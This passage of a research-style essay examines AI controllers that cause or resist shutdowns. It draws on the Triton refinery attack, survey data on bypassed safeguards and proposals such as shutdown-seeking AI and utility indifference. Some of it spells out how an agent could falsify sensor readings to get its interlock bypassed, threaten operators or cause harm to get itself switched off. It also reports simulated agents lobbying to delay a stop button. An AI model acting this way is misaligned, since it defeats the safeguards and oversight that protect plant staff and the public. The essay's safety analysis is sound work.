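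Petro Rabigh called in Schneider Electric. E&E News, which interviewed people close to the case, reports that specialists tested the controller on site, took it back to a laboratory and found nothing very unusual. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the specialists attributed the trip to a mechanical failure. The accounts differ slightly, but in both the engineers looked for a fault in the unit, not an intruder. The refinery restarted after a week while the attackers were still in its network.

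Two months later, at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, the safety system tripped again. The engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor, and nothing was wrong with the process. Six controllers had started a safety shutdown because their redundant processors, which should hold matching programs, had failed a check on the code. The refinery stayed down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue.

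This time the engineers searched more widely and noticed unexplained traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. A team from the oil company Saudi Aramco then found the malware. At first nobody could rule out an insider.

The attackers apparently didn't want either trip. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Triton Safety Instrumented System Attack*, they programmed the malware to return a failed controller to normal running, and to overwrite itself with meaningless data if the controller didn't recover in time. Both measures were precautions against discovery. An American indictment of a Russian programmer alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to stop the safety systems from working while everything looked normal. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarises the charges, which no court has tested,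 and attributes both shutdowns to a fault that the malware caused.

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reached a similar view based on the attacker's choice of target. Someone who controls a safety controller can cause a needless shutdown or block a necessary one. But the plant's ordinary control system is easier to reach and offers many more ways to stop the process, so an attacker who goes to the trouble of reprogramming the safety controllers probably wants to block a shutdown. This reasoning doesn't prove intent, though E&E News's sources also thought the trips were unintended.

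SANS's reasoning applies more strongly to an AI controller. The tank's controller already runs the process, so it can cause a stop without breaking into the interlock. Perfectly securing the safety controllers would only protect the tank against the opposite problem, in which the interlock is prevented from stopping the process.

The first diagnosis matters most in this case for understanding induced trips. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues (2022), in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study*, note that the plant's main source of support for its safety system could not at first identify the failures as a cybersecurity problem, and that the owner consulted specialists only after repeated failures. They want operators trained to recognise possible cyberattacks when dealing with faults. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the intrusion before the August shutdown. It judged that staff had a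 good chance of noticing 14 of them and could have used those to understand the attack in under ten days.

In June the engineers did not have a list of the signs. They had one controller that had tripped for no visible reason, which equipment sometimes does, so their guess was reasonable, though wrong.

### How likely is it that a given trip was induced?

Bayes' rule can show how suspicious the engineers should have been, or how suspicious the tank's supervisor should be after an unexplained trip. The calculation needs rates that nobody has measured for AI controllers, so every number in this example is invented.

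Suppose 1,000 identical tanks each have their own AI controller. Each tank trips by accident twice a year, which makes 2,000 accidental trips. Ten of the controllers also trip their tanks deliberately, ten times a year each, which adds 100 trips. If a supervisor knows only that a tank has tripped, the chance that its controller tripped it deliberately is 100/2,100, or 4.8%.

Now suppose investigators find no faulty part. They fail to find one after 20% of accidental trips and 90% of induced ones. They also check the controller's score and learn that it was losing points heavily just before the trip. That is true of 10% of accidental trips and 80% of induced ones. If these two pieces of evidence are independent, the supervisor can simply count the trips that fit:

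| What the supervisor knows | Induced trips | Accidental trips | Chance that the trip was induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tank tripped | 100 | 2,000 | 4.8% |
| ... and nobody found a faulty part | 90 | 400 | 18% |
| ... and the controller was losing points | 72 | 40 | 64% |

In general, if *N*ᵢ induced and *N*ₐ accidental trips happen in a year, and the evidence turns up after a fraction *e*ᵢ of the first and *e*ₐ of the second, the chance is

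*N*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / (*N*ᵢ*e*ᵢ + *N*ₐ*e*ₐ).

A confident but wrong diagnosis can greatly reduce the apparent chance that the controller induced the trip. If investigators blame a part, as they do after 80% of accidental trips and 10% of induced ones, that chance drops from 4.8% to 0.6% (10/1,610), and most supervisors would close the case. Something like this seems to have happened at Petro Rabigh in June.

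The result also depends heavily on how many controllers induce trips. If only one of the 1,000 does, the 64% in the last row falls to about 15%. A supervisor has no good way to know how many do, and the experiments on current AI agents don't provide that number.

The number of accidental trips matters just as much, and the owner can reduce it. If each tank tripped by accident once every five years instead of twice a year, only four accidental trips would fit all the evidence, against the same 72 induced ones, and the chance that such a trip was induced would be 95%. Frequent spurious trips are usually treated as a problem of lost production, but they also make induced trips harder to identify.

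In this example, a possible gain in the controller's score is stronger evidence of an induced trip than the lack of a faulty part. Such a gain is eight times as common after induced trips as after accidental ones, while the lack of a faulty part is only four and a half times as common. A plant that records pressures and valve positions but not how a trip would affect its controller's score would lack the stronger evidence.

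The calculation also assumes that the agent makes no effort to look innocent. The agent could wait for an ordinary moment when it was losing only a little, or choose a method that let investigators blame a part. Either would bring the chance back down.

### How often people defeat safeguards

People who want to keep a machine running may instead disable its interlock. To find out how common this is, German accident insurers surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. They published the results as DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, where "defeating" a safeguard means disabling it or getting round it.

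On average, respondents estimated that people defeated safeguards on 27.2% of the machines in the companies they knew. This included 17.2% where workers did so temporarily for a particular task and 10% where the change was permanent. DGUV considers permanent defeat especially dangerous because somebody else may use the machine without knowing that the safeguard has been defeated.

People most often defeat the safeguards that hinder their work most. 45.4% of respondents said that movable guards, such as a hinged cover with a switch that stops the machine when it opens, were frequently or permanently defeated. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which hinder work less. When asked which tasks led people to defeat safeguards, 63.3% named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% setting up and 51.1% repairs. Workers often need to watch the machine move during these tasks, but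 opening the guard stops it. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard.

Similarly, in Britain, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* found that managers, supervisors and operators of computer-controlled machine tools all regarded defeating interlocks as normal, though it warns that its sample was small and may not represent the industry.

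DGUV also compared companies by whether a manager had known about a defeated safeguard and let it pass:

| | Managers tolerate it | Managers don't |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident caused by defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as a sign of how much influence managers have. They probably do have some, but the comparison can't show how much. Managers have more chances to find out about defeated safeguards in companies where people defeat them all the time, so the causation could partly run the other way. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees also reported both more defeated safeguards than those from large companies (37.1% of machines against 23.1%) and more managers who knew (59.1% against 45%), so some of the difference in the table may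 come from other ways in which small companies differ.

The 27.2% is a share of machines across many industries, so comparing it with an older German figure for safeguards in metalworking can't show whether things have improved. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined a questionnaire for about 1,000 safety experts with a detailed look at some 200 machines. According to DGUV's summary, it found that over a third of all safeguards on metalworking machines were bypassed.

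The share of safeguards defeated and the share of machines affected can differ widely. Suppose a workshop has ten machines with three safeguards each, and workers defeat one safeguard on each of six machines. They have defeated 20% of the safeguards (6 of 30) but affected 60% of the machines. The newer survey's figure for wood and metal companies, 39.6%, covers industries closer to those in the older study, but it counts machines rather than safeguards, so it is compatible with either a fall or a rise since 2006. Most respondents (57.3%) thought the practice had declined over the past decade, and 18.5% thought it had increased.

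All these percentages are also estimates by people who took an interest in the subject. DGUV recruited respondents at trade fairs and seminars, through journals and on social media. The exact values don't deserve much weight, but the estimates would have to be very wrong for defeated safeguards to be rare.

### From nuisance trips to bypasses

The German respondents mostly described safeguards that stopped a machine correctly but at an inconvenient moment. People have a better excuse to bypass an interlock that stops the machine for no reason. Lundteigen and Rausand list the effects of these spurious trips: lost production, stress on equipment during shutdown and restart, extra danger while the process restarts, and false alarms that can make people lose confidence in the safety system. The international standard IEC 61508 still classes spurious trips as "safe failures" because the equipment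 ends up in its safe state.

That label fits a single trip. After several false trips, someone may bypass the interlock to keep working, and it then no longer protects against a real danger. All of this happened in one night at the National Gallery in Athens, where a guard turned off the alarm. Among DGUV's respondents, 25.7% knew of an accident in which someone had defeated a safeguard, and another 27.1% knew of a near miss.

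There is less evidence for the first step than for the rest. DGUV asked which tasks led people to defeat safeguards, but not how many false trips had come before. Lundteigen and Rausand's point about lost confidence is very plausible, but it is an engineering judgement.

An AI agent could exploit the sequence. No incident or experiment described so far involves an AI agent doing this, so what follows is inference.

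An agent that wants its interlock bypassed has reason to fake the danger rather than create it. If the tank's controller overheated the tank, the trip would show that the interlock works, and nobody would want to bypass it. If the controller falsified the reading instead, the supervisor would find a cool, undamaged tank and an interlock that had tripped anyway. After a few such trips, the sensor would look unreliable. An agent that only wants to stop may do better by creating a real danger.

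The owner could then conclude that bypassing the interlock saves money. Suppose a needless trip costs €20,000, and the owner expects the interlock to prevent one €5 million accident every 50 years. The interlock is then worth €100,000 a year to the owner, so it breaks even at five needless trips a year. At one needless trip every five years, it costs €4,000 a year, and the owner has no financial reason to bypass it. If the controller raises that to one a month, the cost is €240,000 a year, and a bypass seems to save €140,000.

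The saving isn't real, even if nobody's life is at risk, because the owner's estimate of one dangerous overpressure in 50 years assumed that the controller would try to keep the pressure down. A controller that has worked to get rid of its interlock presumably did so in order to do something the interlock would have stopped.

The agent may not need a permanent bypass. Temporary bypasses were more common in the German survey, and an agent that always knew when the interlock was off could wait for one. It might also time its false trips for start-up or fault-finding, when staff are already inclined to bypass safeguards. It would probably need fewer false trips in a company whose managers tolerate bypassing.

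An agent could also benefit from a well-meant response to a suspicious trip. After the June shutdown at Petro Rabigh, the specialists took the safety controller away to test it. Jeffries and colleagues recommend that plants have other layers of protection, such as pressure relief valves, so that owners can accept the risk of running while they restore a safety system. This is sensible if the other layers are good enough. On the tank, a spring-loaded relief valve would still open at its set pressure if the agent overheated the vessel while the interlock was away for testing. But if the owner relied on the agent to watch the pressure in the meantime, a false trip would let the agent run the tank for a few days without an interlock.

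## Would it be safer to build AI that wants to be shut down?

After an unexplained trip, the tank's supervisor has to guess whether the controller wanted to be stopped. The supervisor wouldn't have to guess if the designers had given the controller that preference on purpose. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building very capable AI agents whose only final goal is to be shut down, meaning that they pursue nothing else for its own sake.

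An agent that wants to be shut down would immediately press any off switch within reach and do no work. So the designers put barriers in the way, and people lift them once the agent has done enough useful work. For example, the switch could sit in a safe that the agent can open only by breaking a cryptographic code. An agent that can't break codes has to finish its tasks to be shut down. If it learns to hack, it will break into the safe and ideally shut itself down before it hacks anything else.

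Designers can match the barrier between the agent and its shutdown to the ability that worries them. If they are worried that an agent will get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. If they are worried that a robot will leave its room, they can put the shutdown button next door. They can also order the agent not to shut itself down, so that it can do so only once it has learned to disobey.

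Eric Zhang's *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) describes a similar idea, named after cartoon creatures that exist to do one task, find existence painful and vanish when the task is done. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026) spells out the order of difficulty that the scheme depends on. The task must be easier for the agent than reaching the switch unaided, which must in turn be easier than harming people. In the cartoon, this order fails when a man named Jerry sets the creatures a task that is too hard for them and they decide that killing him would be easier.

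### The claimed benefits

Goldstein and Robinson claim three advantages. The first is that the goal is easy to define. Nobody can define "human flourishing" precisely enough to train an AI on it, but a designer could define shutdown as the agent's computing use falling below a threshold. Trainers could put a shutdown button in the training environment and give a large reward for every press. The same goal would suit an agent that runs a business and one that writes code.

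Wanting to be shut down also gives an agent less reason to keep gathering resources. Suppose an agent instead wants to have made at least a thousand paperclips. After making a million, it might be 99.999% confident of success, but it could still raise that figure by making more or by recounting, so it never has a reason to stop. An agent that has shut down can't keep checking, and it can't wrongly believe it has succeeded, because an agent that is still thinking knows it is still on. However, this argument applies only after a successful shutdown, and before then the agent may still have reason to gather whatever would make success more likely.

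The third advantage is that an unexpected shutdown reveals a dangerous capability. If the agent in the safe example turns itself off before anyone has opened the safe, its designers learn that it can break the code, and by then it is no longer running. In the tank example, a trip caused by the agent is a nuisance that looks like a fault. Here the designers have set the agent up to cause a shutdown, and they know in advance what it would mean. They would still have to check that the agent hadn't simply crashed.

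It is harder to draw conclusions when an agent doesn't trigger the alarm. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the alarm doesn't help with a dangerous agent that behaves well during tests so that people will release it, or with one that stops wanting to be shut down.

### Conitzer's two sandboxes

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a more detailed design with two sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), one inside the other.

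1. The agent starts in the inner sandbox, which is deliberately weak. Breaking out should take just enough skill that an agent capable of it would start to worry its designers.
2. Immediately outside is an off switch that is simple, fast and reliable.
3. The outer sandbox surrounds both. The designers make it as difficult and slow to escape as they can.
4. A restricted channel, such as text messages, lets the agent do useful work from inside.
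5. The designers tell the agent about the switch and give it the primary goal of shutting itself down that way. If it can't, its secondary goal is to help the people at the other end of the channel.

An agent too weak to leave the inner sandbox helps instead, while a stronger one gets out, presses the switch and stops. The dangerous case is an agent that can't leave the inner sandbox but can do serious harm through the text channel. In Conitzer's view, this would mean that the designers had made the inner sandbox too strong, and the remedy is to give agents a separate way out for each worrying skill.

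One such exit is a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as anyone visits it. An agent could use it by gaining free access to the web or by talking a person into visiting. Another exit is a set of puzzles about what people believe and intend, which open the inner sandbox when solved. The puzzles have to be easier than manipulating a real person, or the agent will manipulate someone first.

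Most tripwires watch for dangerous behaviour that an agent may be trying to hide. Conitzer's tripwire has the advantage that the agent wants to set it off.

### Getting switched off by doing harm

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raised the main objection to building AI that wants to be shut down, which is that it would manipulate people into shutting it down. People normally switch off an AI that misbehaves, so an AI that wants to be off has a reason to misbehave.

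The agent could pretend to be faulty, produce disturbing pictures or threaten to attack a hospital's computers. When Goldstein posted a draft of the paper online in 2023, one critic pointed out that an agent has no obvious reason to stop at threats if real harm would get it switched off more reliably. Greater harm would also work better than minor harm, as long as someone could still switch the agent off.

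An example with invented numbers shows when this happens. Suppose an agent values being shut down at 100 points. Doing its task takes 10 points of effort and gets it shut down 90% of the time, for an expected 80 points. Frightening the operator takes 5 points of effort and works half the time, for an expected 45, so the agent does the task. But if a harder task takes the same effort and has a 30% chance of success, working is worth only 20 points, and the agent does better to frighten the operator. The critic expected this to be usual for the work people most want from advanced AI, because failing catastrophically is much easier than succeeding at something very hard.

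Other agents can also make threats, but they have more to lose. If an agent threatens to damage a building unless somebody gives it money for a factory, people can switch it off, and then it gets no factory. An agent that wants to be off loses nothing if people do this, because that is what it demanded. People would also be more tempted to give in to this agent. Someone who pays for the factory has to trust the agent to keep its promise, whereas switching the agent off ends the danger directly.

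Conitzer's secondary goal doesn't remove the problem, because if shutdown always takes priority, no amount of helpfulness outweighs even a slightly better chance of being shut down.

A tank controller built to seek shutdown would have no reason to turn up the heater if it could freely use its own off switch. It could switch itself off, and a backup could take over. If a barrier blocks the switch, overheating the tank may be the quickest way to make the supervisor disconnect the controller. The barriers that make the agent useful can therefore also give it a reason to create danger.

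### Goldstein and Robinson's reply

Goldstein and Robinson treat manipulation as a sign that the designers have built the barriers badly. Suppose an agent meant to make cute animal pictures makes disturbing ones to get itself turned off. Once it is off, the designers can change the next version so that this no longer works. They argue that a decisive objection would have to show that nobody can build effective barriers, and they think this would be hard to show.

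This seems too much to ask of the critics, because a designer choosing between safety methods needs to know whether barriers are likely to work, not whether they are certain to fail. It is also much easier to learn from a failure that produces an unpleasant picture than from one that bursts a tank.

One proposed remedy is a slow shutdown. If the agent misbehaves, operators cut its computing power until it is almost off and can no longer manipulate anyone, then leave it in that state for a while. Suppose an agent loses a point for every hour until it is completely off. Completing its task would get it switched off in 10 hours, and misbehaving would get it switched off in one, so it misbehaves and loses 1 point instead of 10. If operators respond with a slow shutdown that takes 50 hours, the agent loses 50 points by misbehaving and does better to complete its task.

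The weakness of slow shutdown is that operators might abandon it and cut the power immediately if the agent is causing real harm. If the chance of this is *q*, an agent that misbehaves loses *q* + 50(1 − *q*) points on average, which is less than 10 whenever *q* is above about 82%. An agent can raise *q* by doing something worse. Slow shutdown could therefore discourage minor misbehavior while making it more attractive to cause a serious emergency, unless the agent is harmless the moment its computing power drops.

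Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only during development. They think these agents are unlikely to harm anyone, so researchers could test training methods on them and then use the same methods to build agents with ordinary goals for release. The public would never be exposed to an agent that gains by being switched off. But the released agents wouldn't set off the alarm either, and a training method that works for one goal might not work for another.

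### Should people give in to threats?

Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought people should commit in advance to shutting such an agent down whenever it makes a plausible threat. They would lose the agent's work but have less harm to fear, and the designers would have to keep improving the barriers.

The commitment makes real harm unnecessary, because a threat is enough to get the agent shut down. It also makes threatening more attractive than working. In the example with two ways to get shut down, frightening the operator would now succeed every time and earn 95 points, compared with 80 for the easy task, so the agent would do it on its first day.

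Letting an agent get itself shut down by making threats might be acceptable if only a dangerous agent could make a plausible one. The threat would then be another exit from Conitzer's inner sandbox, and using it would require an ability that ought to worry people anyway. Much depends on how operators judge plausibility. If they believe every threat, any agent that can write a menacing sentence can leave, and nobody gets any work from it. If they ask for proof, the agent has a reason to provide some, perhaps by doing a small amount of damage.

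With most agents, people can make good treatment depend on good behaviour. The essay *the case for satiating cheaply satisfied ai preferences* argues that developers should consider giving AI systems what they want when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody catches them behaving dangerously. For example, developers could withhold a high score from an AI that wanted one if it misbehaved. This approach is poorly suited to an agent that wants to be shut down, because to withhold shutdown after the agent had hurt someone, the operators would have to leave it running.

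Eric Zhang adds that the agent might see the arrangement as a threat, because it wants to be off and people keep it on until it works. A sophisticated agent might reason that developers build such agents only because the agents give in, and so refuse to work on principle. If it then simply waited, it would be useless but harmless, but if it looked for another way to get shut down, it could be dangerous.

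### How the agent leaves

An agent that wants to be shut down can achieve this in ways that its designers would hate. Conitzer gives the extreme case of an AI that shuts itself down by blowing up the world. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an agent that regards every copy of itself as itself might try to destroy the world to make sure that all the copies are permanently off. An agent that wants to stay off permanently may also worry that people will restart it.

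Much depends on the exact goal. An agent that wants the button pressed may find a way to press it without shutting down, then press it repeatedly to be sure. If it only wants to be off, it may ignore the button and shut itself down another way, such as with explosives. As a compromise, Conitzer proposes giving the agent the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, with instructions to do so quickly and with little effect on anything else. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to specify "little effect".

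Goldstein and Robinson think that an agent would usually choose the simple route to shutdown, because people might stop it if it first tried to disable them. They add that people who noticed such an attempt could let the agent shut down. But this second point weakens the first, because an agent that gets its shutdown even when the attempt fails loses little by trying.

A shutdown-seeking AI might also leave another AI behind to make sure nobody restarts it. Goldstein and Robinson expect shutdown-seeking agents to be careful about building other AIs, since a badly designed one might pursue the wrong goal. This gives them a reason to make the new AI serve their own goals, but those goals needn't include anyone else's safety.

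Conitzer also worries that an agent might delay its own shutdown to help other AIs shut down. Suppose it has a 60% chance of shutting itself down alone and a 90% chance if similar agents help one another. Its help doesn't cause them to help it, but if they all reason alike, its decision to help is evidence that they will decide the same way. Some theories of rational choice count such evidence as a reason to act, while causal decision theory, which considers only what an act brings about, does not. An agent that acted on this evidence would stay active in the world when its designers wanted it to shut itself down immediately. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down without help from other AIs, which might be enough. He admits that the worry sounds fanciful for current systems, but the proposal is meant for systems that can reason at least as broadly as people.

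### What operators do after a trip

The design can also fail if the company strengthens the sandbox every time an agent escapes. Suppose ability is measured on a single scale, and an agent becomes dangerous at 100. The inner sandbox holds any agent below 60. An agent at 65 escapes and shuts itself down, so the company strengthens the sandbox to 70. The next agent, at 75, does the same, and the company goes to 80. After three more rounds, the sandbox holds any agent below 110. An agent at 105 can now harm people but can't reach the switch, so the company no longer gets a warning.

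Each step would have looked reasonable, since the agent that left had done no harm and the company had lost an expensive worker. Factory managers who tolerate bypassed safeguards face a similar temptation. Conitzer thinks a restart could make sense after people have studied how the agent got out and learned something that makes them comfortable continuing. Just making the exit harder would defeat the purpose. Eric Zhang would rather make the tripwire too easy to trigger than too hard, since people can always turn an agent back on, though he thinks they should consider it carefully first.

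A sandbox that goes years without tripping creates a different problem, because people may come to depend on the agent before it works out how to leave. If it was running a hospital's medicine supply, losing it could do more harm than running it had. Going back to an older model might not help, because the agent may have got out using something new in the world, such as a published method for breaking the code on its safe, which the older model could also read about. For this reason Conitzer prefers exits that an agent either finds immediately or never finds. Such exits would also limit the time the agent wastes trying to escape.

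### Would training produce this goal?

The argument so far assumes that the agent wants to be shut down, but training might give it a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent that learns to value pressing the shutdown button for its own sake. Such an agent would want to disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism so that it could keep pressing it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how the training could have the opposite of its intended effect. Trainers often reward progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself, because this speeds up learning. Rewards learned from human choices can also favour progress, since people tend to prefer situations that lead to good outcomes. Suppose an agent gets 100 points for shutting down and 1 point for each step towards the switch, and loses nothing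 for stepping back. It can earn 500 points by stepping back and forth 500 times, so it is better off staying on.

Marklund and colleagues proved, in a simple model, that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour when the real goal is rarely available and a step towards it is easy to repeat. Shutdown fits the first condition unusually well, because an agent can achieve it only once. They give the example of an agent in the video game Montezuma's Revenge that had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward gave it credit for getting near the goal, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

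A goal learned in training may also fail to carry over to new situations. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For each function that favours shutting down in an unfamiliar situation, there is another that swaps the values of shutdown and some state the agent can keep returning to. This second function fits the training equally well, and it favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. So the chance that the agent favours shutdown is at most a half, and it falls as the number of such states grows.

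Krakovna and Kramár were concerned with agents that resist shutdown, but the same reasoning would apply to an agent trained to seek it. Thorstad rejects their assumption as unrealistic because current models do apply what they learn to new cases. He argues that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one either. That seems right, and it makes the theorem a weak reason for pessimism. But his argument doesn't show that a wish to be shut down would carry over to other settings, particularly if trainers rewarded it in one artificial environment with a clearly marked button.

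If the training did work, it might raise a moral problem. Zhang notes that an AI that has experiences could suffer from wanting not to exist.

### What would have to be true

Conitzer sets out conditions under which the design would certainly prevent a dangerous AI. He represents each agent by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list *D*, there must be another list *E*, lower on every score, such that:

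- any agent with the abilities in *E*, or more, can leave the inner sandbox;
- before building an agent with *D*, people build and fully test one that lies between *E* and *D*;
- that agent leaves at once and presses the switch;
- people then immediately stop building stronger agents.

It follows that nobody ever builds an agent with *D*, because they would have met the weaker one first and stopped.

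The requirement that *E* be lower on every score is hard to meet. If an agent that scores 10 for hacking and 90 for persuasion is dangerous because it can manipulate people, then an agent that scores, say, 5 and 60 must already be able to get out. Neither agent could open a safe that takes a hacking score of 50, so the designers also need an exit that an agent can open by persuasion.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and uses them mainly to show what could go wrong. The danger of threats suggests another assumption, that the agent finds it easier to do its work than to get switched off by doing harm. Researchers could test some of these assumptions better than others.

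| Assumption | What a test could reveal |
|---|---|
| Every dangerous ability opens an exit in time | Whether agents find the exit before they can do harm with abilities that people already know about |
| Abilities grow in small steps | How far apart past models were, but not how big the next jump will be |
| An agent that can reach the switch presses it at once | How agents behave in a simulation, if they don't recognise it as a test |
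| People stop building stronger agents after a trip | Very little in a laboratory, since it depends on companies and governments |
| Working is easier than doing harm | How often agents threaten simulated operators as their tasks get harder |

Researchers could run the last test cheaply on current language models. They could tell a model that its only goal is to be shut down, give it increasingly difficult tasks and let it write to a simulated operator who controls the switch. They could then vary how the operator responds to complaints, threats and damage. If models began to threaten the operator once the tasks became hard, that would directly support the central objection. If they didn't, the result would be only mildly reassuring, because ordinary safety training, rather than the barriers, might be holding the models back.

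Existing shutdown experiments don't test whether AI that wants to be shut down would be safer. Thorstad reports that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen, but nobody had given those models a reason to want it.

Conitzer hopes that the shutdown goal could serve as an extra safeguard alongside other methods, and that it might help even if the designers had overlooked some dangerous abilities. He doubts that anyone can prove in general that adding it would do no harm, since an AI that stayed on might have been good for people. A more ordinary reason for doubt is that the agent might make threats to get itself shut down. An agent that only had to run the tank would have no reason to frighten its supervisor until somebody gave it the goal of being switched off.

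## Which designs remove the reason to trigger a trip?

An agent may cause a stop it gains from or resist one it loses from. Designers could try to avoid both problems by making a stop worth exactly as much to the agent as carrying on. This means setting *V_P* equal to *V_U* in the inequality for an induced trip, (*h* − *g*)(*V_P* − *V_U*) > *c*. The left side is then zero, so the agent gains nothing by causing a trip.

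### Paying the agent for a stop

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed correcting the agent's score to achieve this. Soares and colleagues later applied the idea to an agent that acts once, sees whether somebody has pressed its stop button and then acts again. The agent has a normal goal, *U_N*, and a shutdown goal, *U_S*, which rewards it for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, its score is *U_N*. If somebody does, its score is *U_S* + *f*, where

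*f* = E[*U_N* | no press] − E[*U_S* | press].

E is the expected value given the agent's first action. Adding E[*U_N* | no press] gives the agent the value it would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting E[*U_S* | press] removes the value it expected from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one. The agent still shuts down after a press, because shutting down maximizes *U_S* and *f*, which depends only on its earlier action, is already fixed.

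In the tank example, causing a trip was worth 16.6 points to the controller because it ended the scoring. With the correction, the controller scores −21 on average if it turns up the heater and −20 if it leaves the heater alone, whether or not the tank trips. It therefore leaves the heater alone, however reliably it could cause a trip.

The reward for being shut down has to change with the agent's prospects. Soares and colleagues point out that with a fixed reward, an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown could win a lottery and then have a reason to prevent shutdown, or suffer a loss and have a reason to cause it.

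Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* uses a simulated agent that runs a car factory to illustrate the problem. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people turn against petrol and press a button that makes the agent lose points for petrol cars. If the agent doesn't lobby them, they press it after six time steps. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's output to lobby for an earlier or later press.

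With the original rewards, the agent lobbied to delay the button press. When Holtman raised the reward for electric cars after the press to 2 points, the lobbying stopped. At 2.5 points, the agent lobbied for people to press the button sooner. Holtman then had the agent calculate its own correction at the moment of the press. With this change, the agent didn't lobby in either direction, even when one step of lobbying could have moved the press by five time steps.

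### The coin and the mechanical arm

The correction pays the agent its average score in the runs where nobody presses the button, but the agent can influence which runs those are. Soares and colleagues show this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

Now suppose the agent builds a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[*U_N* | no press] = 10. The agent scores 10 after heads, and after tails the arm stops it and the correction gives it 10 on average. It therefore expects 10 points instead of 5, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

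The tank's controller could do the same. Suppose it loses 5 points on an easy shift and 35 on a hard one, and half of its shifts are hard. If it sets an alarm rule that trips the tank on every hard shift, only easy shifts run without a trip. Its expected loss is then 5 points on every shift instead of an average of 20, so the correction rewards it for causing trips.

The controller has to set this up before it knows which kind of shift it will get. If it waited until a hard shift had begun, and the correction took that into account, the reward for stopping would be −35, the same as for carrying on. Soares and colleagues also warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that people press the button for it.

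They suggest a different kind of reasoning might fix this. *Human Control* describes a later design, called causal indifference, in which the agent asks how it would do if somebody set the button's state from outside, whatever the agent had done to influence it. If something holds the button unpressed, the arm makes no difference to the coin, and the agent expects 5 points either way.

Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for a stop. By contrast, Soares and colleagues proved that their own agent wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that construction machinery under its control also obeyed a stop command.

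Armstrong's original version seems to avoid the coin trick in another way. It makes the agent indifferent to the result of a random event, preferably a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. The correction compares only runs with the same history up to that event. In the tank example, a danger signal could start a measurement that lets the trip go ahead 999 times in 1,000. The controller would then value every trip as if the measurement had blocked it.

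A controller that tripped the tank during a hard shift would gain nothing, because it would score as if it had worked the shift. One that overheated the tank would score as if the trip had not happened, which is a strong deterrent if a burst tank counts against it. The owner would have to accept that the interlock ignores one real danger in 1,000. If the trip already failed on one demand in 100, this would raise the failure rate from 1% to about 1.1%.

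### What indifference leaves uncorrected

An indifferent agent may still trip its interlock if doing so helps with its task. In another of Holtman's simulations, the factory agent could press the button itself or disable it permanently. When either action reduced that step's production by 1%, the agent did neither. When the actions did not affect production, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and waiting. When they raised production by 1%, it always did one or the other.

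This is the case where *c* is negative in the inequality. For example, if the tank's product sells for more when the controller runs the tank hotter, an indifferent controller may push the pressure past 10 bar for the higher price alone. Holtman's remedy is to build the agent and the button so that pressing or disabling the button takes substantial resources.

The agent also has to keep its correction. Holtman simulated a character that offered the agent free petrol cars to give up the correction. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. When Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty for changing its own goal, the agent refused until the offer reached 5,006 cars.

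In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that indifference can depend on trivial amounts. Carey analysed simple games in which an AI system has a 10% chance of having a faulty goal and a human can order it to shut down. In some games, the system can avoid the state in which the shutdown button works.

In one game, the system gets a large reward for shutting down, so both faulty and sound systems shut down and the human gets nothing from either. In two other games, a system that is stopped receives whatever reward it would have expected from continuing once it had reached the button. The system lets people stop it if avoiding the button would reduce its reward even slightly, but a faulty system avoids the button if doing so would increase its reward even slightly, perhaps because it can reuse the button's hardware.

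Keeping the system exactly indifferent doesn't solve this, because its choice is then often undefined. Carey considers letting the human break ties, but shutting down would always tie with the best alternative, so the human would make every decision.

This objection is less serious for induced trips than for resistance to shutdown, because a designer can add a small penalty for causing a trip, so that an otherwise indifferent controller prefers not to cause one. But the penalty also discourages trips that are needed. An indifferent controller already has no reason to trip the tank when a weld starts to leak, and the penalty would make it prefer to leave the tank running.

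### Having no preference about when to stop

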